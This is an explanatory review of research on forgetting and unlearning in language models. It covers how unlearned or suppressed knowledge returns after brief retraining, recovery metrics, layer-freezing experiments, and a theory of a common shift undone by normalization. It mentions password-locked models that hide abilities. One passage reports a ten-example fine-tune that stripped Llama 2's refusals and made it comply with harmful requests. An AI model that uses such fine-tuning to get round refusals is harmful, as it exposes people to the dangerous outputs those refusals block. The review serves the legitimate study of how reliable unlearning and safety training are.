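For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge. The model regained most of the test answers without being retrained on any of them. In one dataset, the retraining questions came from different school and university subjects than the test questions.

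The results differed when Deeb and Roger first used fine-tuning to teach the model random birth years for random names. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35% after the other two methods. They suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and therefore easier to remove. If so, experiments that add facts by fine-tuning and then try to remove them will overstate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining.

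Deeb and Roger also used the birth years to check the test itself. They gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen any of the birth years, and it answered at most 31.2% of the test questions correctly. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the retraining taught the model almost nothing about the other people. If the original model answers nearly everything correctly, a model that knows nothing will still have a recovery rate of around 30%, so any rate below 35% is close to no recovery.

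As a further check, they built a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress only some of the answers. Accuracy on the suppressed birth years fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. In password-locked models, too, the suppressed abilities are known to be present.

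### When similar or unrelated text is enough

Two studies from 2026 examined more closely what the retraining data must have in common with the missing knowledge. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, used a benchmark with 200 invented authors. They made a model unlearn ten of the authors, retrained it on one of two sets of questions, and then asked it for the ten authors' full names, with questions such as who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date. The first retraining set asked for other facts about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors.

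The questions about other people worked much better. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, retraining on them brought the missing names back within a few updates, even though they contained no information about the ten authors. Retraining on questions about the ten authors themselves had no effect even after many updates, although those questions included the names ("In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?"). The retraining that worked seems to have restored the model's tendency to answer a certain form of question, which is close to what Zheng and colleagues mean by task alignment.

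Yoon and colleagues also found that, on a benchmark about the Harry Potter books, retraining on meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler brought back about as much as retraining on text about Harry Potter. This result is harder to interpret because they measured how many word sequences the new answers shared with the original model's answers, and took the best score at any point in the retraining. If unlearning had left the model writing nonsense, it could have gained points just by writing normal sentences again.

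In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied the same effect in networks small enough for a person to read the weights. The networks learned to detect several logical clauses, each a combination of inputs that must all be on. The researchers then erased one clause and retrained the network only on the others. The erased clause came back within 60 passes through the data in 83% of runs with one erasure method and 46% with another.

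In both cases the erasure had barely changed the weights, and retraining moved them back along almost exactly the same line. Hinton and Plaut had proposed this process in 1987. However, Kodama and colleagues counted only correct detections, so a network that responded more often to everything would also have scored higher.

In a third method, the researchers trained a new network to imitate the old one, using only data without the erased clause. By contrast, retraining this network on the other clauses never brought the missing one back, because the network had no earlier state that included it.

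Training on unrelated text does not always restore suppressed knowledge, even when the knowledge is still there. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a network to suppress a secret it had memorised. Fifty steps of training on background text from the same domain did not restore the secret, although a probe could still read it perfectly. One step of training on the secret itself did restore it, but that result alone proves little, because the training text was the answer and even the unedited network needed two steps by the same measure.

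### From quick recovery to retained knowledge

The argument that these experiments have in common can be written as four premises:

1. After brief retraining, the model answers questions that it could not answer before.
2. The retraining examples do not contain the answers, and nobody could work the answers out from them.
3. A similar model that never had the knowledge does much worse after the same retraining.
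4. No other difference between the two models explains the gap.

If all four are true, the model must have had the knowledge before the retraining started.

As a shortcut, people often argue from speed alone that the knowledge was hidden, reasoning that so little training could not have taught the model so much. This argument has some support, because prior knowledge does make learning faster. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed a model as it learned the code numbers of medical terms. The model stopped improving by the tenth pass on terms whose codes it already had some hidden knowledge of, but continued to learn the others through the twentieth.

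The reverse does not follow, because a small number of examples can teach a lot. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that if a model is undecided between many possible rules, a single example can rule out most of them. Some early progress may also come from learning the format of the answers, which has little to do with the underlying ability. They propose to measure how much a model absorbs from its training data, in bits:

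absorbed information = Σᵢ (error on example i before learning from it − final average error on new examples)

The error is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer using the model's predictions, so it is large when the model gave that answer a low probability. If the model already had the ability, the error should drop almost at once and the sum stays small, whereas a model that has to learn the ability keeps making errors for longer and its sum grows. Donoway and colleagues argue that accuracy and the number of examples cannot reliably distinguish the two cases, since both kinds of model can start with the same score and improve with more data.

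When an ability returns after retraining, the retraining may have taught it from scratch. For isolated facts, a good way to check is to test the model on facts that were not in the retraining data. This does not work for a general skill, because practice on some problems is expected to help with others. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that they could not use their test on a skill such as programming. For such skills, showing that the model retained the knowledge depends on comparing it with a model that never had the skill.

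The choice of that comparison model matters a lot. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network relearned most levels of a deleted grammar faster than a network starting from random weights, though more slowly the longer the fine-tuning had lasted. But a random network also lacks the rest of the grammar, so it would be slower in any case. The control used by Jain and colleagues is better because it could already write stories and lacked only the twists. A similar control for a large language model would require repeating the pretraining without the relevant data, which few people can afford.

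When a control is available, its score can go into the calculation:

recovery index = (recovered − control) / (original − control)

All three are scores on the same test after the same retraining. The index is 0 if the model does no better than the control, which never had the knowledge, and 1 if it does as well as the original. If retraining fully restores a share s of the facts and leaves the rest at the control's level, the recovered score is s × original + (1 − s) × control, so the index equals s.

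Here is an invented example. A model scores 80% on a set of questions. After fine-tuning on another task, it scores 30%. Retraining on different questions brings it back to 70%, while the original model stays at 80% after the same retraining. The simple ratio of Deeb and Roger would be 70/80, or about 88%. Now suppose that a control model gets 35% after the retraining:

(70 − 35) / (80 − 35) = 35/45 ≈ 0.78

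Most of the knowledge seems to have survived. But if the control gets 65%, the same recovery looks very different:

(70 − 65) / (80 − 65) = 5/15 ≈ 0.33

In this second case, retraining can produce most of the improvement even in a model that never knew the answers. The index is also much less certain, because it now depends on a small difference. If the true recovered score were five points lower or higher, the index would be 0 or 0.67. An error of that size is realistic, since Deeb and Roger put the margin of error of their own accuracy figures at up to about 5.5 points.

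A low index is weaker evidence than a high one. Deeb and Roger note that if each fact were hidden in a different part of a model's weights, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. A model can also resist retraining for reasons unrelated to what it knows. In *DETER* (2026), researchers actively suppressed the learning of biomedical text during pretraining. The resulting models were harder to train on that text afterwards than models that had never seen it. Such a model could do worse than the control and end up with an index below zero, which would reflect its resistance to training rather than how much it knows.

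## Changes in the lower layers, and what freezing them shows

According to Zheng and colleagues, the model lost access to the old facts because the first steps of training on the new task undid its task alignment, mainly by changing the lower layers, which process the text first. If they are right, freezing those layers during the new training should preserve much of the old performance.

### Two stages of training

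A training run changes millions of weights, so Zheng and colleagues reduced it to two directions: the overall change in the weights during the first 150 steps of Task 1, and the overall change from step 150 to the end. They moved the weights by different amounts along each direction, measured the error on old and new questions at every point, and plotted the path of training on the resulting map of the model's error.

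In the first stage, the error on the new questions falls steeply while the error on the old ones rises steeply. The gradients of the two tasks point in opposite directions in this stage, so a step that helps one task harms the other. In the second stage, the model learns the new people's facts, and the error on the old questions dips slightly before climbing again. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the error dips because the model is relearning how to answer this kind of question and climbs because it is storing new facts, but they did not test the two effects separately.

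The path's sharp turn at step 150 is weak evidence of two stages, because the axes of the map are the changes before and after that step. If the run were split at any other step, the path would also seem to turn where it was split. The collapse early in Task 1 is better evidence.

### The angle between two updates

To find out where in the model the two stages differ, Zheng and colleagues compared the changes to each weight matrix, the grid of numbers that a layer uses to turn one list of numbers into another. Call the change during one period of training ΔA and the change during another ΔB. Each can push the hidden state only in certain directions, which together form its column space. For every main direction u in the column space of ΔB, the researchers found the closest match ũ within the column space of ΔA. The angle θ between the two follows from their lengths:

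cos θ = ‖ũ‖ / ‖u‖

They then averaged the angles. An average near 0 degrees means that the two updates act on the hidden state in the same directions, while one near 90 degrees means that the updates are almost orthogonal, with hardly any directions in common.

Training on Task 0 changed the weights in nearly the same space as pretraining had, except in the input embedding, the table that turns each token into its first hidden state. The changes in the first 150 steps of Task 1 stayed close to the space of Task 0. Later steps changed the weights in different directions, most clearly in the input embedding and roughly the bottom six layers. The difference depended more on a layer's position than on which of its matrices the researchers examined. The researchers concluded that the lower layers are crucial for task alignment.

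The angles can't show whether the first 150 steps undid the Task 0 training or continued it, because reversing the sign of every number in ΔB leaves its column space, and therefore the angle, unchanged. Only the rise in error shows that these steps worked against the Task 0 training.

A large angle can also arise by chance. The hidden state in this model has 768 dimensions. If ΔA covers r of them, a random direction has an average cos² θ of r/768, so the typical angle is 60 degrees when r is 192 and larger when r is smaller. An update of only 150 steps may cover few directions. Zheng and colleagues do not compare their angles with this chance level.

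They also tracked the hidden states along their principal component, the direction in which they vary most. The states shifted along it around the time of the collapse and shifted back later, starting in the lower layers and spreading upward. By the end of Task 1, the two shifts had almost cancelled out, but accuracy on the old questions was still only 11%. Something other than a lasting shift along this component must therefore have been preventing the model from recalling the old facts by then.

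### The theory

Zheng and colleagues support their account with a mathematical analysis of a much simpler network, a stack of L linear layers with residual connections. A residual connection means that each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + Wₗ xₗ₋₁

The analysis makes three assumptions about each layer:

1. The weights are small: ‖W‖ ≤ δ.
2. Fine-tuning changes them only slightly: ‖ΔW‖ ≤ ε. (Here ε is the size of the change, not the learning rate.)
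3. The change is orthogonal to the existing weights: WᵀΔW = 0.

The third assumption provides the link to hidden knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the weights turn an input x into Wx. Afterwards they produce Wx + ΔWx, and the two parts are at right angles:

(Wx)ᵀ(ΔWx) = xᵀ(WᵀΔW)x = 0

The old signal is still fully present, with something new added in another direction, though later layers might process the sum incorrectly. For a full layer, including the residual connection, Zheng and colleagues argue that the shift is still nearly orthogonal to the principal component, with an overlap of at most order δ + ε.

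They then limit how far the final output can move:

‖shift in the output‖ ≤ L ε (1+δ)^(L−1) ‖x₀‖

Each altered layer adds an error of at most ε times its input. Each of the other L − 1 layers can stretch the signal by at most 1 + δ, and the L errors add up. With 12 layers, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the output can move by up to about 20.5% of the length of the input. The formula leaves out the small extra effect of changes in several layers acting together, which raises the limit to 21.6%.

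This bound depends only on the first two assumptions, so it would also apply to an equally small update that erased facts. The limit on the overlap with the principal component doesn't need orthogonality either, because a small shift can't have a large component in any direction. Orthogonality, the third assumption, is used only in the simplest step, where the old and new signals are at right angles.

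That assumption is also hard to satisfy. If W is a square matrix of full rank, its outputs already span every direction, so only ΔW = 0 can be orthogonal to it. Real weights could meet the condition approximately, but the angles measured at the time of the collapse do not show this. The first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same space as the earlier training, and the nearly orthogonal updates came after the model had lost access to the old facts.

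A linear stack is also far simpler than a real language model. Its matrices multiply into a single matrix, so the whole stack can compute only what one linear layer could. It has no attention, which moves information between positions in a text, and no normalization, which rescales hidden states to a standard size. The lack of normalization may be important, because Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a common shift of all the old facts and find that normalization can reverse that shift.

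The theory also doesn't explain why the lower layers should matter most. In the bound, freezing any layer removes one of the L errors, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the top layers would work about as well if every layer met the assumptions. To single out the lower layers, they assume that orthogonal updates occur only there, and then count only the shift that those layers cause. Freezing them necessarily reduces the shift calculated this way, so evidence that the lower layers matter most has to come from experiments.

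### Freezing the lower layers

In the main experiment, Zheng and colleagues froze the input embedding and some of the lowest layers throughout Task 1. They compared this with plain sequential training, replay and four established remedies for forgetting. The table gives the best score for each remedy among runs that learned at least 99% of the new task.

| Training on the new task | Old task (%) | New task (%) |
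|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Gradient projection | 13.3 | 99.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| LAMOL | 18.9 | 99.9 |
| Task vector | 22.6 | 99.4 |
| Eight layers frozen | 39.7 | 99.9 |
| Seven layers frozen, early stop | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 20% of old data | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 50% of old data | 80.6 | 99.9 |

Freezing clearly helps, but it accounts for slightly less than the full rise from 11% to 44%, because the 44% run also stopped as soon as accuracy on the new task passed 99%, while the plain run continued to the end. Without the early stop, freezing eight layers gave 40%.

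Freezing seven layers closed only about two fifths of the gap in old performance between plain training and the 96% reached in the recovery test, while replaying 20% of the old data closed more than three quarters. Replay did not prevent the early collapse, but it helped the model recover the old alignment as training went on.

The other remedies failed for different reasons:

- Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that seem important for the old task. Its importance scores did not pick out the lower layers, and a penalty ten times stronger held accuracy on the new task to 94% without helping the old one.
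- LAMOL has the model write its own examples of the old task to replay. Of 24,000 such examples, fewer than 20% remained after the researchers removed duplicates, badly formatted questions and those that did not match real old data.
- The task-vector method subtracts part of an earlier weight change from the model. Accuracy on the old task could reach 31%, but accuracy on the new one then fell to 96%.
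- Gradient projection blocks movement along the direction that the weights took in the first 150 steps. That direction varied too much between runs. Across ten runs, the average cosine similarity was only 0.4, where 1 would mean that every run took the same direction.

The task-vector result is a poor test of whether reversing the first stage would restore the old task. One pass through the new data takes 2,500 steps, and the researchers subtracted the changes from at least the first 12 passes, so they removed much of what the model had learned about the new people along with the early damage.

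### Are the lower layers special?

Freezing seven or eight layers left less than half of the weights free to change. Some of the benefit might come from changing fewer weights, wherever they are. Freezing a similar number of weights in higher layers would test this, but Zheng and colleagues report no such run.

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) included this kind of control. They froze one group of weights at a time, with the same number of weights in each group, and measured how much less the model forgot. When models were trained on Korean text, freezing the output embeddings that received the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of six settings. (The output embeddings are the vectors that turn the last hidden state into logits.) Freezing the same number of weights in the input embedding made almost no difference.

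This does not refute the lower-layer account, because Han and colleagues measured how well models predicted ordinary text and did not test them on old facts. Korean also uses many tokens that are rare in the models' earlier data and leaves many familiar ones unused. When the new data was English instructions, freezing the output embeddings helped much less. Freezing the MLPs, the blocks that process each position separately, removed 28% to 45% of the forgetting. Task 1, with its familiar English questions, is closer to the English case. But freezing the input embedding alone did little in either case, which casts some doubt on the importance Zheng and colleagues attach to it. They froze it together with the layers above, so their results do not isolate its effect.

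*How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) presents a more direct challenge. It describes training a 28-layer language model on five tasks in sequence. With the last 5 layers frozen and only the first 23 trained, the model learned the new tasks about as well as with full training and avoided most of the forgetting. Changes to the lower layers alone were evidently not enough to cause it. One explanation that fits both experiments is that old answers depend on the lower layers producing hidden states that the upper layers can use. Freezing either set of layers would limit the mismatch between them. Testing this would require freezing the lower and upper layers in turn on the same task.

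### Freezing on realistic tasks

Zheng and colleagues also tried freezing on several existing models and datasets. The table gives average scores after the last task in three sequences. The first is TRACE, the mixed benchmark in which two scores had dropped to zero and rebounded. The second is a knowledge editing task, in which Llama 3 8B Instruct learned 10,000 facts in ten batches. In the third, a much smaller model, Pythia 410M, learned about 1,023 concepts in ten batches.

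| Layers frozen | TRACE | Knowledge editing | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 62.5 | 36.0 |
| 1, after the first task | 47.8 | 70.9 | 37.0 |
| 2, after the first task | 48.8 | 70.7 | 42.2 |
| 3, after the first task | 50.3 | 56.3 | 39.6 |
| 3, from the start | 53.2 | 53.8 | 33.7 |
| 6, from the start | 51.9 | 51.5 | 30.3 |

On TRACE, freezing three layers from the start removed the zeros. After the science task, the model scored 51% on Chinese posts and 58% on monetary policy. But the science score still fell to about 24% by the end, the same as without freezing, so that drop probably had a different cause from the zeros. The runs with one and two frozen layers have identical scores on Chinese posts, to two decimal places, at seven of the eight stages. This looks like a copying error, so small differences in the TRACE column deserve little weight.

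In knowledge editing, freezing one or two layers helped, but freezing three or more made the average score worse than no freezing. Freezing three layers after the first batch preserved more of what the model had already learned but lowered its score on facts it learned later. The model ended with 59% on the first batch, compared with 21% under plain training, but only 38% on the fifth, compared with 58%.

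Freezing more layers also made the model worse at recalling new facts when the wording changed. With six layers frozen from the start, the model learned the first batch of facts perfectly in their original wording but got only 73% right when they were reworded, compared with 97% without freezing. After one more batch, the frozen model's score on the original wording of the first batch had dropped to 41%, compared with 82% without freezing. A plausible reason is that the upper layers had to store all the new facts alone, so each batch interfered more with the previous one. Freezing six layers also hurt performance on the concept task, where accuracy on reworded questions about the first batch fell from 25% to 11% before training on the second batch began.

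Zheng and colleagues recommend freezing several layers from the start when a new task resembles what the model already does. When the format and the facts are new, they recommend freezing only one or two layers, after the first task. The advice is sensible, but they derived it from these same results. The theory does not predict how many layers to freeze, and it covers only the shift in old outputs, not the ability to learn.

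Zheng and colleagues repeated the ten-example training that had switched off Llama 2's refusals, this time with some layers frozen. The model complied with 80% of harmful requests when three layers were frozen and 1% when six were. This is the most dramatic result and the hardest to interpret, because the examples taught the model to act as an "absolutely obedient" assistant, and a model that still refuses may have failed to learn that task. Checking whether the frozen model had adopted the new persona on harmless requests would help to show whether freezing protected its refusals or just prevented it from learning. Zheng and colleagues say they do not offer freezing as a defence against jailbreaks.

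Fine-tuning on mathematics is a more balanced test because the researchers measured both new and old skills. Training lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's average score on five general tests from 68.9 to 64.2. With one layer frozen, the average fell to 66.1, and the mathematics scores were almost the same as without freezing. The learning rate had a far larger effect than freezing. At four times the rate, with no layers frozen, the general average fell to 22.7.

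### Measuring how far alignment reaches into an answer

None of these experiments measures task alignment directly. Weiwei Wang tries to do so in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* by scoring each token of the answer and counting the tokens from the start until the score falls below 0.7. Wang reports that ordinary training aligns only about the first three tokens. If later training disturbs those, the rest of the answer can go wrong too, because the model generates each token based on the ones before it.

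The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Wang tested it on two text-classification datasets whose answers are short labels, so it is unclear what the reported depths of more than 12 tokens mean. To create cases of spurious forgetting, Wang froze the bottom 30% of the layers, which is close to what Zheng and colleagues did to prevent it. The resulting models had an alignment depth of about three tokens, the same as after ordinary training. For true forgetting, Wang used long, intensive training. The method reportedly told the two kinds apart with 86% to 91% accuracy, but it may therefore have been distinguishing only two ways of training a model.

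## How new facts can hide old ones and then uncover them

Palit and colleagues found that a model can lose old facts and then regain most of them without retraining on them. They trained a small transformer on facts about invented people until it knew them all, then fine-tuned it only on new people. Within 30 steps, its recall of one group of old facts fell to 53%. As training on the new people continued, recall rose to 93%, then slowly sank to about 75%. They call these three phases collapse, recovery and erosion.

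The recovery is unusually good evidence that the old facts had survived, because nobody retrained the model on any of them, changed the prompt or trained a probe. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) had reported a similar effect in *Reawakening knowledge*, where models trained on documents in a fixed, repeating order began to recover a forgotten document shortly before it came up again. Those models were still being trained on the old documents, however, whereas Palit and colleagues never showed their model the old facts again.

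### Four groups of invented people

The model first learned about two groups, A and B, each with 2,000 people. As in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. For each attribute, the researchers randomly split the possible answers in half. People in A got their answers from the first half and people in B from the second. If Boston was in the first half, for example, only people in A could have been born there.

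For fine-tuning, the researchers created 500 new people in two versions. In version B′, all the answers came from the second half, as in B, while in version C they came from both halves.

Fine-tuning on C reduced recall of the old facts only slowly, to 94% after 1,000 steps. Fine-tuning on B′ caused the collapse and recovery of A described above, while recall of B barely changed during the collapse. Both cases added the same number of new people, so limited capacity alone cannot explain the collapse, which depended on where the new answers lay.

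### A memory made of keys and values

To find out why, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler model, an associative memory. It stores each fact as a link between a key, representing the fact's subject, and a value, the answer. A, B and B′ each contained 128 facts, and there were 32 possible answers, divided into two halves of 16.

Each key is a list of 128 numbers with two parts:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1−α) eᵢ

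The first part, μ, is the same for every fact, while the second, eᵢ, is random and specific to fact i. Both have length 1, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. In the biographies, the common part comes from the wording, since every sentence about a hometown begins in much the same way. The main simulations used α = 0.5.

The network turns a key into an answer in three steps:

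1. A first weight matrix turns the key into a hidden state: h = W₁k.
2. A normalization layer divides the hidden state by its length and multiplies it by a constant, so that all hidden states end up equally long.
3. A second weight matrix, the readout, turns the result into logits, and softmax turns these into probabilities.

The researchers trained this network on A and B together, then on B′ alone. It went through the same collapse, recovery and erosion as the transformer.

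### Why all the old facts move together

When the network trains on a new fact b, the gradient step changes W₁ so that the hidden state for b moves opposite to δ_b, the direction in which the error rises fastest. Because every key passes through the same W₁, the step also moves the hidden state of each old fact a, by an amount that depends on how much the keys for a and b overlap.

The random parts of two keys barely overlap. With 128 numbers in each, their typical overlap is only about 0.09, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. The common parts overlap by exactly α. To a good approximation, then, every new key overlaps with every old key by α, and the effects of all the new facts add up to

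rate of change of hₐ ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average of δ_b over the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact a is, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction at the same speed. This movement is the common shift.

At the start of fine-tuning, the errors on the new facts mostly point in the same direction, so they add up to a larger shift than if they cancelled out. The network has learned answers from both halves, so its guesses about unfamiliar keys are spread over both. Every correct new answer is in the second half, so every correction moves probability from the first half to the second. The corrections differ only in which answer they favour within the second half, and these differences largely cancel.

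The network also learns what the new facts have in common much faster than what distinguishes them. The common part of the error enters every hidden state with a weight of α, or 0.5, while the error of a single new fact enters its own hidden state with a weight of only 1/128, 64 times smaller. The network therefore learns to answer from the second half, and stops giving the answers for A, well before it learns which answer belongs to which key.

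### An example with three answers

Suppose someone in A comes from Boston. The table shows invented logits for Boston, another city in the same half, and a city in the half with the new answers.

| Answer | Before fine-tuning | After the shift | Shift subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (correct) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rival in the old half | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| City in the new half | 2 | 6 | 2 |

If these are the only candidates, the probability of Boston falls from 84% to 26%, and the model now gives the wrong city. But Boston still scores two points higher than its old rival, so the model still has the information that distinguishes this person from others in A.

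The shift raises the new city's logit by about 4 for everyone in A, so a researcher can measure it by averaging the change over many people. Subtracting 4 from that logit gives Boston the highest logit again. The subtraction cannot supply the answer, because it is the same for everyone and contains no information about where each person comes from.

Real damage would remain after subtracting the shift. If fine-tuning had also lowered this person's logit for Boston from 5 to 2.5, subtracting the shift would leave Boston at 2.5, behind its old rival at 3. Such changes, which differ from fact to fact, cause erosion.

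The simple model behaved much like the example. Its accuracy on the facts in A fell as low as 17%, but even then the correct answer ranked first among the 16 answers in its own half for 93% of those facts.

### How normalization reverses the shift

The old facts come back because normalization rescales the shared and individual parts of a hidden state together to a fixed total length. If the individual part has length 3 and there is no shift, it takes up the whole normalized length. Adding a shift of length 4 at right angles makes the total length 5, which leaves the individual part with three fifths of the normalized length. A growing shift therefore weakens the individual part's contribution to the answer.

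Palit and colleagues derive an equation for how the size of the shift changes over time. In words, the shift grows or shrinks according to two quantities, each averaged over the new facts:

- The shared margin is how strongly the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the network's current guesses. It is positive at first, because moving toward the second half helps. It soon falls to nearly zero, because the shared direction cannot pick out the right answer within that half.
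- The individual margin is how strongly the individual parts of the hidden states favour the correct new answers. It is negative at first, because the network is confidently wrong about keys it has never seen.

While the individual margin is negative, training increases the shift because this weakens the individual parts and so lowers the error. Once the network has learned the new facts, the individual parts point to the right answers and the shift weakens correct predictions, so training can lower the error further by shrinking the shift. The old keys contain the same common part as the new ones, so the shift shrinks for the old facts too.

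The account depends on the network being confidently wrong at the start, which is realistic. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found in *How do language models learn facts?* that as soon as a transformer began to learn facts about particular people, it also made overconfident predictions about people it had never seen.

In the simulations, a more detailed version of the equation matched the measured shift to within 1% of its range. This is a good check on the derivation, but the equation used margins measured during training, so it did not predict from the data alone when the new facts would be learned.

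The old facts can return only if their individual parts and their readout weights survive the collapse. The individual parts survive because the random parts of the keys barely overlap. The readout weights for an answer change only while the network gives that answer some probability on the new facts, and it soon stops giving any to the answers of A. The readout weights for A's answers changed by about 5% during the collapse and 10% by the end of fine-tuning, compared with more than 60% for the answers in the other half.

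The recovery is incomplete, partly because errors on the new facts drive the shrinking of the shift, which slows as those errors disappear. The readout also becomes permanently biased toward the new answers. When the researchers kept the readout fixed, recall of A recovered to 61% instead of 56%.

Meanwhile, each old hidden state drifts toward the answers of whichever new facts happen to have similar keys, and no opposing force pulls it back. When the network got a fact in A wrong, it named the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as that of a random new fact. (In a different setting, *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* traces slow loss to accumulated noise in the weight updates.)

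### Taking the ingredients away

Removing each of the three ingredients in turn shows that the structure of the data produces the collapse and normalization produces the recovery, as the explanation predicts. The less the keys have in common, the slower the collapse, until only gradual forgetting remains. Forgetting is also only gradual when the new answers come from both halves. The old hidden states still move together almost as far, but the movement favours the second half only about a tenth as much. Without normalization, or with a different nonlinear function in its place, the old facts collapse and never recover.

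Another experiment shows that the collapse and the lasting damage are largely separate problems. At every training step, Palit and colleagues removed the component of the update that acts on the common part of the keys. This prevented the collapse entirely, and the network still learned the new facts. But after 5,000 steps, recall of A was 45%, slightly worse than the 51% without the intervention.

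Replay also raised the lowest recall more than the final recall. Including 16 of the 128 old facts in the training raised the lowest recall of the others from 17% to 50%, since retraining on some old facts counteracts a shift that affects them all. But it raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%. A method that seems very effective early in fine-tuning may therefore do little for final recall.

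### Subtracting the shift in a transformer

A transformer trained on the biographies meets the same three conditions. It has normalization layers, the sentences share their wording, and the researchers had confined the new answers to one half. They tested the explanation in two versions of the transformer, one with MLP blocks and one with only attention. The collapse was deeper in the attention-only version.

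For each attribute, they measured how the logits for the first token of the answer had changed since the start of fine-tuning, averaged the changes over everyone in A, and subtracted that average from the logits. In the transformer with MLP blocks, this raised recall at the bottom of the collapse from 53% to 99%. In the attention-only version, where recall had fallen to 12%, it made recall nearly perfect again. The subtraction removed the collapse but not the slow decline.

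Each half contained at least 60 possible answers for every attribute. A model without the facts that guessed from the right half would therefore be correct less than 2% of the time if the answers were equally common. The subtraction could have restored the model's preference for the right half, but the ability to pick the correct answer within that half must have come from the model itself.

In the opposite test, the researchers kept the average change and removed the individual ones. Recall still collapsed and recovered, but it did not fall as far, especially with MLP blocks. The shift leaves many correct answers only slightly ahead of wrong ones, and individual changes then put the wrong ones ahead. The individual changes alone did not cause a collapse in either version, so the shift seems necessary for the collapse but not enough to explain all of it.

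If the recovery begins once the model has learned enough about the new people, its timing should depend on that learning and not on the number of steps. Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and the batch size in the attention-only transformer. The lowest point moved from step 34 to step 100, but the model always knew between 36% and 44% of the new facts at that point. With 125 new people instead of 500, the model already knew 89% of the new facts at the lowest point, so the threshold is not universal. In the associative memory, where the researchers could measure the individual margin directly, the shift peaked when that margin turned positive, however many new facts there were.

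### Removing one direction from OLMo 2

The explanation is harder to test in a language model trained on ordinary text, because nobody controls how its facts are stored. Palit and colleagues tracked 422 real-world facts, on subjects such as company headquarters and citizenship, in OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the model got 87% of them right.

They fine-tuned it on new facts about either invented people, each with a randomly chosen employer, birth city, citizenship and language, or real products whose manufacturers the model could not name. No new answer began with the same token as any old answer, so the new answers served as the second half.

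Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93%, then began to collapse. For most of the facts that the model had been getting wrong, the right answer already ranked above all other possible answers but below some continuation that was not an answer. A few steps of training on plainly stated facts corrected this before the collapse began.

In OLMo, the old facts appear in many different sentences, so there is no single set of hidden states to average. The researchers therefore looked for the shift in the weights. The change in a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one direction in the input and produces one direction in the output. If the new facts all push the hidden states the same way, that push should account for most of the largest piece, known as the top singular direction.

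The researchers subtracted this piece from the change in each of the 112 weight matrices in the model's layers and tested the edited model. The piece made up about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. As a control, they subtracted a random piece of the same size. The table gives the percentage of facts recalled for the smaller of two sets of invented people.

| New facts | Step | Old facts, no edit | Old facts, top direction removed | Old facts, random direction removed | New facts, no edit | New facts, top direction removed |
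|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 | 100 | 66 |

The edit used no old facts, so it could not have taught them to the model. At step 80 with the invented people, the edit recovered 49 of the 59 percentage points lost since fine-tuning began. With the real products, it recovered 24 of the 32 points lost by step 400. The model therefore still had most of the knowledge it seemed to have forgotten.

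The edit also removed much of what the model had learned about the new facts, so it might merely have returned the model to an earlier stage of fine-tuning. To check, the researchers compared the edited and unedited models at points where both knew equally many new facts. With the real products, the edited model recalled more of the old facts, so the edit did more than reverse some of the training. When both models knew 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model 73%. When both knew 66%, the gap was smaller, at 79% against 72%.

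The random control is less informative than it looks because a random direction probably has little to do with the hidden states that ordinary text produces, so removing it may have had almost no effect on the model. Removing the second-largest piece would be a stricter test, since that piece also comes from the real update. The link between the top direction and the common shift is also less direct in OLMo than in the smaller models, where the researchers could check that removing the direction moved the old hidden states along the shift. At the lowest point of the collapse, the cosine similarity between this movement and the shift was 0.97 in the transformer with MLP blocks and 0.75 in the one without.

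### Why recall returned in only one case

With the invented people, recall of the old facts fell, made a modest recovery while the model learned the new facts, and then gradually declined. At step 400, it was still less than half its original level. With the real products, recall fell less at first but kept declining even after the model had learned every new fact.

Palit and colleagues explain the difference by whether a subject gives any hint about its answer. An invented name gives no hint about a randomly assigned employer. The shared direction can steer the model toward the right group of answers but not to the right answer within that group, so it soon stops being useful, and normalization can reverse the shift. A product's name does give a hint, since a car is likely to come from a carmaker. The shared direction therefore keeps improving the model's predictions, and training does not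 push the model to undo it.

This fits the theory, but the two sets of facts also differ in other ways, as Palit and colleagues acknowledge. One uses invented names and has 66 possible answers, while the other uses real names and has 407 manufacturers. A cleaner test would keep the same products and shuffle their manufacturers. If the old facts then returned, the hints would be a much more convincing explanation.

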